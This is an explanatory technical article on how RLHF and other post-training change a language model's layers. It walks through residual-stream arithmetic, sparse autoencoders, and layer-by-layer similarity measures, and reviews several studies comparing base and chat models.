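# How RLHF changes the late layers of a language model and how far it leaves middle-layer features intact

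## The claim and the parts of a model it concerns

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it produces a chat model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards responses that people prefer.

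A common view is that pretraining builds representations of topics, facts, tone and so on, mostly in the middle layers, and that post-training leaves these largely alone and reshapes the late layers, which turn them into words. Naseem (2026) makes a similar claim in a survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, writing that RLHF mainly affects the components that start a response and set its style, while the circuits for knowledge and reasoning stay much as they were. Naseem gives a single citation for that sentence, so it is better read as a statement of the view than as evidence for it.

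In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues against the related idea that RLHF is a removable safety filter on a neutral core. Lin correctly points out that instruction tuning and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. This doesn't settle the claim about layers, because training can change every weight in a network and still leave most of its internal representations recognizable.

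If middle-layer features survive post-training, researchers and developers can build a tool once on the base model and use it on every chat model derived from it. These tools include probes (small classifiers that detect a property, such as the truth of a statement, from the model's internal state), sparse autoencoders (explained below), and monitors that some developers run to check internal states for signs of trouble. A tool may go on producing plausible readings that no longer mean what they did on the base model if the features don't survive.

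### Layers, the residual stream and the readout

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately.

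Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer as

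$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Numbering the layers from 0 to $L-1$ and adding everything up gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

The final vector $h_L$ is the original token vector plus every layer's addition. The readout turns it into a prediction: $y = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_{\text{out}})$. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalized vector by this matrix gives each token a score, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

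The residual stream is a sum, so whatever one layer adds to it stays there until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues note. A middle-layer feature is therefore available to every later layer and to the readout.

The sum also has an awkward consequence for anyone comparing two models. Give both the same input and write $\Delta$ for the chat model's value minus the base model's. Then

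$$\Delta h_l = \Delta h_0 + \sum_{k<l} \Delta(a_k + m_k).$$

Suppose post-training changed what each of 32 layers adds to the residual stream by one unit. After the last layer, the streams of the original and post-trained models would differ by 32 units if the changes all pointed the same way, and by about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, if they pointed in unrelated directions. In both cases the difference is largest after the last layer, even though every layer changed by the same amount. A late layer whose weights did not change will also add something different, because its input is different. The stream itself grows with depth, so the relative difference rises less steeply, but a large difference in the late layers may still have begun much earlier.

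### What happens at different depths

Much of the claim's appeal comes from a picture of what different layers do: early layers process tokens, middle layers build features, and late layers sharpen the prediction of the next token. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit version of this picture. The researchers deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, and in some models swapping the last two layers was nearly as bad, but changes to the middle layers did much less harm. The researchers proposed four stages of processing based on these and other measurements, on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

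In the first, the model assembles tokens into words and names. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) has since located this assembly by copying activations (the network's internal values) from one run into another. In Llama2-7B it takes place at layer 1. Across twelve models, it takes 1 to 5 layers in those that encode word order by rotation, the usual method today, and 5 to 10 in those that use an older learned encoding.

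In the next stage, the model builds features. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. From about the midpoint, "prediction neurons", MLP units whose output raises the scores of particular tokens, became more common, and they were densest at roughly 85% of depth. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumbered them, and the predicted distribution narrowed.

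Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, shows a similar break. Csordás and colleagues skipped its layers, mostly on ten grade-school mathematics problems, and measured the downstream effects. Layers in the second half mattered for the token the model was about to produce, but skipping them at earlier positions barely affected later tokens, except for a few special layers at the very top. A change confined to late layers would therefore act mainly on the token being produced. It could still have a large effect on the whole reply, because each token becomes part of the model's input, and opening with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" changes what follows.

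This picture has weak points, partly because some of its evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the readout to a middle layer as though it were the last: $\text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_{\text{out}})$. Intermediate vectors may not use the same directions as the final one, so an uninformative result could mean either that the model has no prediction yet or that the lens cannot decode it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) instead used a tuned lens, which learns a separate linear correction for each layer, and found guesses at the next token from the first layer onward. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses.

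A more serious problem for the claim is that the late layers choose the answer to multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues found that the models moved the valid options (A, B, C and D) near the top of the ranking in the first half of the network and chose among them in the second half. To check, they took activations from a question about sentiment and inserted them while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the activations were inserted early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted late. The choice of answer is part of a response's substance, so even a change confined to late layers could affect more than style.

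Lad and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. They note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Researchers also divide the layers differently. A rough convention puts the middle layers at 30–70% of depth and the late layers in the last 30%, but one of the studies below counts 20–80% as middle. Knowing what each layer does is also not enough to predict which layers further training will change.

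### From base model to chat model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by minimizing $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example response. This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to a small, curated set of conversations.

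Preference tuning comes next. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices, so that $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ estimates the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

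The second term penalizes distance from a reference model, usually the SFT model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that without such a constraint, the model's language drifts. The penalty compares only output probabilities, so it does not directly limit how much any particular layer can change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, minimizing

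$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model. Writers sometimes use "RLHF" to include DPO. Xiao and Zhu (2026) list DPO among the improvements to RLHF in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

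Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) credits RLHF with improving instruction following, safety and general usefulness, and RLVR with improving reasoning.

All this makes trouble for the obvious experiment, which is to take a base model and the chat model released with it and see what differs. For the weights $\theta$,

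$$\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}} = \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{preference}} + \Delta_{\text{RLVR}},$$

and the comparison yields only the total. A large shift from SFT could hide a small one from RLHF, or RLHF could partly undo what SFT did. Isolating RLHF takes the checkpoint from just before it and the one from just after, and few developers publish both. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, approached the problem from the other side. They chose the OLMo 2 models and an early Mistral chat model because these have checkpoints with SFT and no preference tuning. Their results are clean, and they concern SFT.

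Evidence conflicts on whether all kinds of post-training change a network in the same way. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) creates many new features and drops many old ones, while reinforcement learning adds few and keeps most of the original ones. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the two methods affect the weights in essentially the same way. These findings may be compatible, since similar patterns in the weights can go with different features. The second paper's reinforcement-learning models include AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B and deepseek-math-7b-rl, both built for mathematics, so its conclusion may not apply to training on human preferences.

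### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature here means a direction in activation space that represents a recognizable property of the text or of the model's state, such as the passage being in French or the user having asked a question. When the property is present, the residual stream has a large component along that direction. Researchers think that models represent many more features than the stream has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Single coordinates of the activation vector then mean little, and finding the features takes some work.

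A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual instrument. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations at a chosen layer, and it tries to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $n$,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

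The encoder produces $f$, a list of $m$ strengths, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives the training loss in a common form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}\|_2.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. ReLU alone would not keep the number of active features small, because it lets small positive values through, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. The penalty includes the length of each decoder column because otherwise the SAE could shrink every strength and lengthen every column to compensate, making the penalty almost zero. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

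A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of four numbers, $x = (2.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4)$, and a dictionary of eight features with no bias terms. Suppose the encoder gives zero for five of them and these strengths for the other three:

| Feature (invented label) | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Question | 1.0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
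| Polite request | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Sum | | | (2.0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4) |

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in two places, so the squared error is 0.02. The strengths sum to 3.5 and each direction has length 1, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.035. Adding the squared error gives a loss of 0.055.

Suppose post-training makes the model respond more strongly to polite requests, so that the third strength rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The rebuilt activation becomes (2.0, 0.6, 1.7, 1.2). It has moved a distance of 1, and the cosine similarity between old and new (1 means the same direction) is about 0.95. A comparison of raw activations would show a change, but the same three directions still describe the vector, and only the strength of one has changed. If post-training had instead changed the activation along a direction missing from the dictionary, the SAE would have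 left that part in its error or spread it over features that fit badly. The claim that the features survived is true only in the first case, and a single similarity score does not distinguish the two.

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the text and layer it was trained on. A good reconstruction shows that the dictionary can describe the activation, but not that the model computes with those features or that a human label for one of them is right.

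### Four questions in one sentence

"RLHF changes the late layers" can mean at least four things:

1. On the same input, the activations of the base and chat models differ most in the late layers.
2. The weights of the late layers changed most.
3. Training has to act on the late layers to produce the gain in behaviour.
4. The changed late layers do their job even on top of unchanged earlier ones.

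Activations can differ most in layers whose weights did not change. For example, post-training might add one modest feature in a middle layer that marks the text as a request from a user, and existing late layers might already respond to such a mark by producing an answer. The weights would have changed in the middle, but activations would differ most near the output, where the effects accumulate. Replacing the base model's late layers with the chat model's would have no effect, because those layers never changed. At the other extreme, training might rewrite only the readout matrix. The residual stream would then be identical in both models at every layer, and only the token scores would differ.

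Something close to the second case does occur. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes fine-tuning for a tutoring task in which most of the update was in the output projection and the rest of the computation hardly changed. With training signals meant to preserve varied responses, the output projection's share of the update fell to 66–80%, and in one setting to 41%. When adjusting the readout cannot satisfy the objective, earlier parts of the model have to change. Whether adjusting the readout is enough for RLHF is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, a preference for politeness and a refusal that depends on recognizing a dangerous request.

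In real training runs, too, changes in activations across layers have not always matched changes in weights. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found that activations changed more towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Larger updates to the later layers could explain this, so Billa forced every layer's weights to move by the same proportion at each step. With plain next-token training, activations still changed more towards the output in GPT-2, but not in a small Pythia model. None of these runs used RLHF, but the result is a reason not to infer one kind of change from the other. Earlier work also disagrees on where the weights move most. Lad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Panigrahi and colleagues in which fine-tuning mainly affected the middle layers.

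A layer can change a great deal during training without being a useful place to train. Zhao and colleagues found that SFT changed the late layers most, in both activations and attention weights. But when they trained only part of the network, training the middle block gave better results on mathematics problems than training the top fifth of the layers. Of the early findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the gain comes from the late layers.

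Experiments that join the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its chat version provide evidence about the last of the four readings. If the hybrid behaves like an assistant, the late changes are enough to produce that behavior without the earlier ones. The chat model's middle layers may still have changed, and a probe or SAE built on the base model would have to work despite those changes.

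## Comparing activations layer by layer

The simplest test of the late-layer view is to run the same text through a base model and its chat version, record the residual stream after every layer, and measure how similar the two models are at each layer. If post-training mainly reshapes the late layers, similarity should stay high through the middle of the network and fall near the output. SFT often produces this pattern, while reinforcement learning has produced several different ones. In both cases, the result depends on the similarity measure and the test text.

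A prompt of 50 tokens produces 50 vectors at each layer, so researchers have to decide which to compare. Many average the vectors, which captures the general content of the prompt but can dilute a change at a single position. Others use only the vector at the last token, where a chat model is about to begin its reply.

### Three measures of similarity

Suppose researchers run $n$ inputs through a base model and a chat model, both with $d$-dimensional residual streams. At a given layer, let $x_i$ be the base model's vector for input $i$ and $y_i$ the chat model's. Let $X$ be the matrix with rows $x_i$ and $Y$ the matrix with rows $y_i$.

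Cosine similarity compares the vectors pair by pair:

$$\text{cos}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

Cosine similarity can meaningfully compare the activations of a base model and its chat version because the chat model started from the base model's weights, so their coordinates correspond. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, points out that the measure captures direction independently of length. A chat model that doubled every activation would therefore score 1. A large component that both models share can also hide a change. If the base model's activation is $x = (10, 1)$ and the chat model's is $y = (10, -1)$, the second coordinate has changed sign, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98.

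Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the relations among inputs. First subtract the average row from each matrix, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|\tilde X^\top \tilde Y\|_F^2}{\|\tilde X^\top \tilde X\|_F\,\|\tilde Y^\top \tilde Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to make a table for each model of how similar every input is to every other input, and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses CKA alongside cosine similarity for this reason: it checks whether the relations among tokens survive, and not only whether matching vectors point the same way.

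CKA is exactly 1 if the chat model's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the base model's, or if post-training adds the same vector to the activations for every input. A probe trained on the base model would fail on a rotated copy even though CKA is 1. A feature that marks every prompt as a user's request would add a constant vector, so it would not change CKA.

CKA can also stay close to 1 when post-training removes a feature that accounts for little of the variance. If activations vary along two independent directions, with ten times as much variance along the first as along the second, and post-training removes the second, CKA is still 0.995. With a hundred times as much variance along the first, it is 0.99995.

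CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs. For unrelated random vectors, it is about $d/(d+n)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs. With the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B and 200 inputs, that is 0.95. Real activations vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the bias is smaller in practice, but a CKA of 0.95 is still weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

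Procrustes distance asks how closely the best possible rotation can bring one set of activations onto the other. Center both matrices, scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1, and call the results $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$. Then

$$d_P(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|\hat X - \hat Y Q\|_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\|\hat X^\top \hat Y\|_*},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (its stretching factors along different directions). The distance runs from 0, for the same geometry, to $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Rotation, overall scale and a constant shift leave it unchanged, as with CKA. But CKA squares the singular values and Procrustes distance only adds them up, so small features count for more. In the ten-to-one example, where CKA is 0.995, the Procrustes distance is 0.31. The studies below mostly use CKA and cosine similarity, so their high scores show that the dominant directions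 survived. They leave the fate of smaller features open.

### Supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2

The most thorough layer-by-layer study of SFT, by Zhao and colleagues, appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. It covers four OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. To compute CKA, the researchers averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, using 1,000 examples from each of several benchmarks.

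In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, CKA between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then dropped quickly to about 0.94 at the last layer. The change was therefore concentrated in the last eighth of the network, well after the 80% mark, which the researchers treat as the end of the middle layers.

They also measured how far the average activation had moved, which CKA doesn't measure. The distance was below 1 for most of the network's depth and exceeded 12 within the last five layers. So near the output, SFT shifted all inputs in a common direction as well as rearranging them relative to each other. Part of that jump may be due to scale, because activations grow in the last fifth of the network, where the largest singular value of the activation matrix rises above 500.

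Other measurements suggest that these layers were already distinctive before SFT. The researchers computed the effective rank of each model's activations, which is roughly the number of directions they use. The base and SFT curves had nearly the same shape, with a long plateau through the middle and a collapse in the last fifth. When the researchers predicted the next token directly from intermediate layers of the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers and rose above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within the last 14. As with the logit lens, a low score may only mean that the readout cannot decode a layer. Still, SFT changed activations most in the layers where the base model was already turning them into predictions, which fits the late-layer view well.

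The evidence on weights is less direct. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on a separate dataset and measured how much the attention matrices changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the update was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to just over 0.10 in the last layer. Layers with larger updates had lower cosine similarity (a correlation of −0.79). But both quantities change steadily with depth, so a strong correlation would appear even if the weight updates in a layer had little to do with the difference in its activations.

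#### Training the middle block

If SFT mostly changes the late layers, training only those layers might be efficient. Zhao and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Standard LoRA adds these matrices throughout the network, but the researchers divided each model into five equal blocks and added matrices to only some blocks, keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant.

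On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the best placements in three of the models were:

| Model | Best placement (share of depth) | Accuracy | Standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 20–40% | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2-13B | 20–80% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo2-32B | 20–60% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 9.5 percentage points (10.2% in the abstract) is striking. The other two gains are only 3 points, and each is somewhat inflated because it is the best of several placements. The poor results at the ends of the network are more convincing. Training only the top fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for standard LoRA. The researchers also divided the 13-billion-parameter model into tenths. Accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, peaked at 0.477 when they trained the fifth block and fell to 0.382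 when they trained the last.

The layers whose activations barely moved during ordinary SFT were the best ones to train. A small change in the middle layers can have large effects later in the network, and a similarity profile doesn't show which small changes matter. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between the layers that change most and those that matter most for a task.

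### Released chat models

Most chat models have gone through preference tuning as well as SFT. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) compared five of them with their base models on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias. They computed CKA between corresponding layers and averaged the scores for each pair of models. All five averages were above 0.94, and the later layers had changed more than the early or middle ones. They concluded that tuning changes how the model words its answer and leaves most internal representations intact.

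Their own counts make that conclusion look a little too comfortable. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so that "unknown" is the right answer, and the researchers counted how often a biased answer from the base model became "unknown" in the chat model. Averaging their figures over four categories of question gives:

| Base and chat pair | Average CKA | Biased answer became "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
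| Llama 2 7B | 0.991 | 9% of questions |
| Gemma 7B | 0.981 | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.973 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 64% |

The more a model's answers changed, the lower its CKA. Five pairs from two developers are too few to establish a rule, and an average over layers doesn't show where the extra change occurred. But the ordering suggests that the difference between 0.99 and 0.94 is meaningful, and that a model's behavior can change a lot even when its score is 0.94.

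### How the test text can decide the answer

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B on two kinds of text. Their measure is neither cosine similarity nor CKA. For each text, they took the activation at the last token and found the ten other texts with the closest activations, first in one model and then in the other. The score is the average share of these neighbors that the two models have in common:

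$$M_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^{\text{base}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{chat}}(i)\right|,$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbors of text $i$. With 2,048 texts and $k = 10$, chance would give about 0.005.

On passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages made up mostly of news articles, corresponding layers of the two models were similar at every depth. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions, similarity was much lower in the later layers. Testing only instructions would therefore have given clear support for the late-layer view, even though post-training seemed to hardly change Gemma's activations on web text.

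Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may handle functions that instruction tuning targets, while the early layers parse the input, which a model needs to do with or without tuning. They also mention the possibility that the developers trained only the later layers.

Some of the late divergence on instructions is unavoidable. Both models continue a news passage, but after an instruction the base model may write more instructions while the chat model starts to answer. If the two models are about to produce different tokens and their readouts are nearly the same, their last activations have to differ. A fall in similarity at the very end of the profile therefore mostly confirms that the models behave differently, and how early the fall begins is more informative.

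Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* by comparing questions with statements. They took matched pairs with the same content, such as the question "What is medical code 57.95?" and a sentence stating what the code refers to. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activations of base models and those of reasoning models, which have learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Activations for the statements remained highly similar, while those for the questions diverged. The researchers interpret this as evidence that post-training changes how a model processes a question but not how it represents the fact. They credit techniques such as reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that the models they compared are public releases that may have gone through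 several kinds of training.

Random text can reverse the usual pattern. When Wolfram and Schein fed strings of random characters to models of different architectures, the early and late layers were similar to one another because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers were dissimilar. These models were not base and chat pairs, but the result suggests that the similarity profile of two models can change with the input text.

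Older comparisons are consistent with this picture but do not settle it. Wolfram and Schein cite a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, from the period of BERT and similar early language models, which found that fine-tuning affected later layers more. In 2023, *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* compared single concepts in Llama 2 7B and its RLHF-trained chat version. Using multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, its author subtracted the average activation for one answer from that for the other, then compared the resulting directions in the two models. Cosine similarity began near 1, fell, and for some traits recovered to about 0.9 around layer 11 of 32, so it did not simply decline towards the output.

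### Reinforcement learning

The highest similarity scores come from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA above 0.998 at every layer, in three models and on three kinds of text. The researchers first trained each base model further on about 27 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and science, an intermediate stage called mid-training. They then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for correct solutions. These scores compare each mid-trained model with the same model after reinforcement learning, not a base model with a chat model.

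Base and mid-trained models differed far more, and the profile depended on the model:

- In Granite-3.3 8B, the lowest CKA was at the final layer, about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia.
- In Nemotron-H 8B, CKA on mathematics fell to about 0.41 at layer 48 of 52 and recovered to 0.75 at the end.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest value was about 0.71, at layer 29 of 32, on ordinary web text. On mathematics it was 0.78.

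The largest changes were all in late layers, but in two of the three models they came before the final layer. Llama's activations changed more on web text than on mathematics, so knowing what a model had trained on was not enough to predict which test text would show the most change.

The near-perfect CKA scores after reinforcement learning are not surprising, given how little the weights changed. In Granite, mid-training changed the weights by 17.5% of their original size, and reinforcement learning changed them by 0.03%. Yet on 200 held-out mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised Llama's success rate from 43.1% to 64.6% and Nemotron-H's from 61.6% to 83.0%. A model's behavior can therefore change considerably even when CKA stays close to 1. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing the base and final models would also have been misleading, because nearly all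 the internal change between them came from mid-training.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found much larger shifts in *The Reasoning Trap*. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already a chat model, and trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They trained one version to call external tools, such as a search function, and another to solve GSM8K problems.

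For the tool-trained version, CKA with the original model declined smoothly with depth on tool-use prompts, with no sudden drop in a few late layers. Attention and MLP outputs, measured separately, followed the same curve, though the MLP values were slightly lower. But a second analysis of the same trained model found that CKA fell sharply in the first few layers, to between 0.86 and 0.88, on both tool-use and mathematics prompts. Although the researchers describe the two patterns as similar, a smooth decline and an early drop suggest different starting points for the change.

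The mathematics-trained version is the clearest counterexample to the idea that training changes only the late layers. Its CKA with the original model stayed above 0.9 at all layers on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests for tools that were not available. The model had seen no tool-use examples during this training, and it also became more likely to invent tools that did not exist. The drop in CKA may overstate the change because the requests are very similar, many of them beginning with "Please use the" and a tool's name. CKA removes what the inputs have in common and compares the rest, so a modest change could lower the score a great deal on such uniform prompts.

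The two studies' results differ partly because they tested the models on different text. Runwal and colleagues used Wikipedia, web pages and mathematics problems, and did not test prompts as far from the training data as Yin and colleagues' tool requests. The choice of text can't explain the whole difference, because the tool-trained Qwen model also shifted on ordinary mathematics problems. The size of the weight updates may explain the rest, but Yin and colleagues do not report how large theirs were.

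Both studies rewarded success at tasks, whereas RLHF rewards responses that people prefer. The studies show that reinforcement learning can leave the activations almost unchanged or alter them from the first layers on, but they don't show which result RLHF is closer to.

### Why a difference can grow without late weight changes

The residual stream is a running sum, so if the similarity between the base and RLHF models' activations falls towards the output, the drop may only reflect small differences accumulated over many layers. Separating the difference each layer introduces from the difference already present in its input helps measure how much of the drop comes from this accumulation.

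Write $F_l$ for what layer $l$ of the base model adds to the residual stream, and $G_l$ for what the same layer adds in the chat model. The streams entering the layer are $h_l$ and $h'_l$, and $\Delta h_l = h'_l - h_l$ is the difference between them. After the layer, the difference is

$$\Delta h_{l+1} = \Delta h_l + \underbrace{\big[G_l(h'_l) - F_l(h'_l)\big]}_{\text{the layer's own change}} + \underbrace{\big[F_l(h'_l) - F_l(h_l)\big]}_{\text{response to inherited change}}.$$

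The first term is the difference passed on from earlier layers. The second is the difference between the new and old weights' outputs on the same input, so it is zero if training didn't change the layer's weights. The third is how much the altered input changes the old weights' output, and it can be large even in a layer whose weights didn't change.

Consider a model with 32 layers in which each layer's own change shifts the stream by 0.01, always in the same direction, and set the response term to zero. The gap is 0.16 after layer 16 and 0.32 after layer 32. If the stream has length 1 and the shift is at right angles to it, cosine similarity falls as follows:

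| After layer | Gap, shifts aligned | Cosine similarity, shifts aligned | Gap, shifts in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.987 | 0.040 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.972 | 0.049 |
| 32 | 0.32 | 0.952 | 0.057 |

When the shifts are aligned, similarity drops by 0.013 over the first half of the network and by 0.035 over the second, even though every layer changed by the same amount. On a plot, the larger second drop would look like a change concentrated in the later layers.

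The gap can grow through the late layers even if their weights don't change. If training changes only the first 16 layers, again by 0.01 each, and each later layer enlarges the difference it receives by 5%, the gap after the last layer is $0.16 \times 1.05^{16}$, or about 0.35. This is slightly more than when all 32 layers changed.

These examples are simplified. In a real model, the shifts differ in size and direction, some later layers may shrink a difference that came from earlier layers, and the residual stream grows with depth, which works against the effect.

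Yin and colleagues found something like this accumulation inside their reinforcement-trained model. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a response used tools correctly or hallucinated them. From layer 20 onward, classifiers trained on the residual stream beat chance by more than 14 percentage points. Those trained on the output of a single component beat it by an average of only 2 points for attention and 4 for MLPs. This compares two kinds of response from one model, but it shows that differences that are hard to detect in each layer's contribution become easier to detect in the sum.

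An accumulation of small shifts across layers fits a smooth decline like the one in the tool-trained Qwen model better than the late drop in OLMo2-32B. For small changes, CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of the gap between the two models' activations. If each of OLMo2-32B's 64 layers had added an equal shift in the same direction, and these shifts had caused the whole fall of 0.06, about three-quarters of the fall would have happened by layer 56, leaving CKA at about 0.954. Zhao and colleagues measured more than 0.98 there. Equal shifts in unrelated directions fit even worse, since they would have produced seven-eighths of the fall by that layer.

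Something particular to the last eight layers must have steepened the curve. They may have changed more than the others, or responded strongly to small differences passed up from earlier layers. The collapse of the activations onto a few directions may also have made CKA more sensitive to differences along them. The profile alone can't separate these explanations. Feeding the base model's activations into one chat-model layer at a time would measure each layer's own change, $G_l(h_l) - F_l(h_l)$, without the differences inherited from earlier layers. Researchers could also control the weight updates during training, as Billa did.

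## Training experiments on which layers change and which matter

Comparing finished models shows where their activations differ, but not why. Researchers who run the training themselves can apply equal-sized updates to every layer, or freeze part of the network and see whether the model still improves. Their experiments suggest that the layers that change most are often not the best ones to train.

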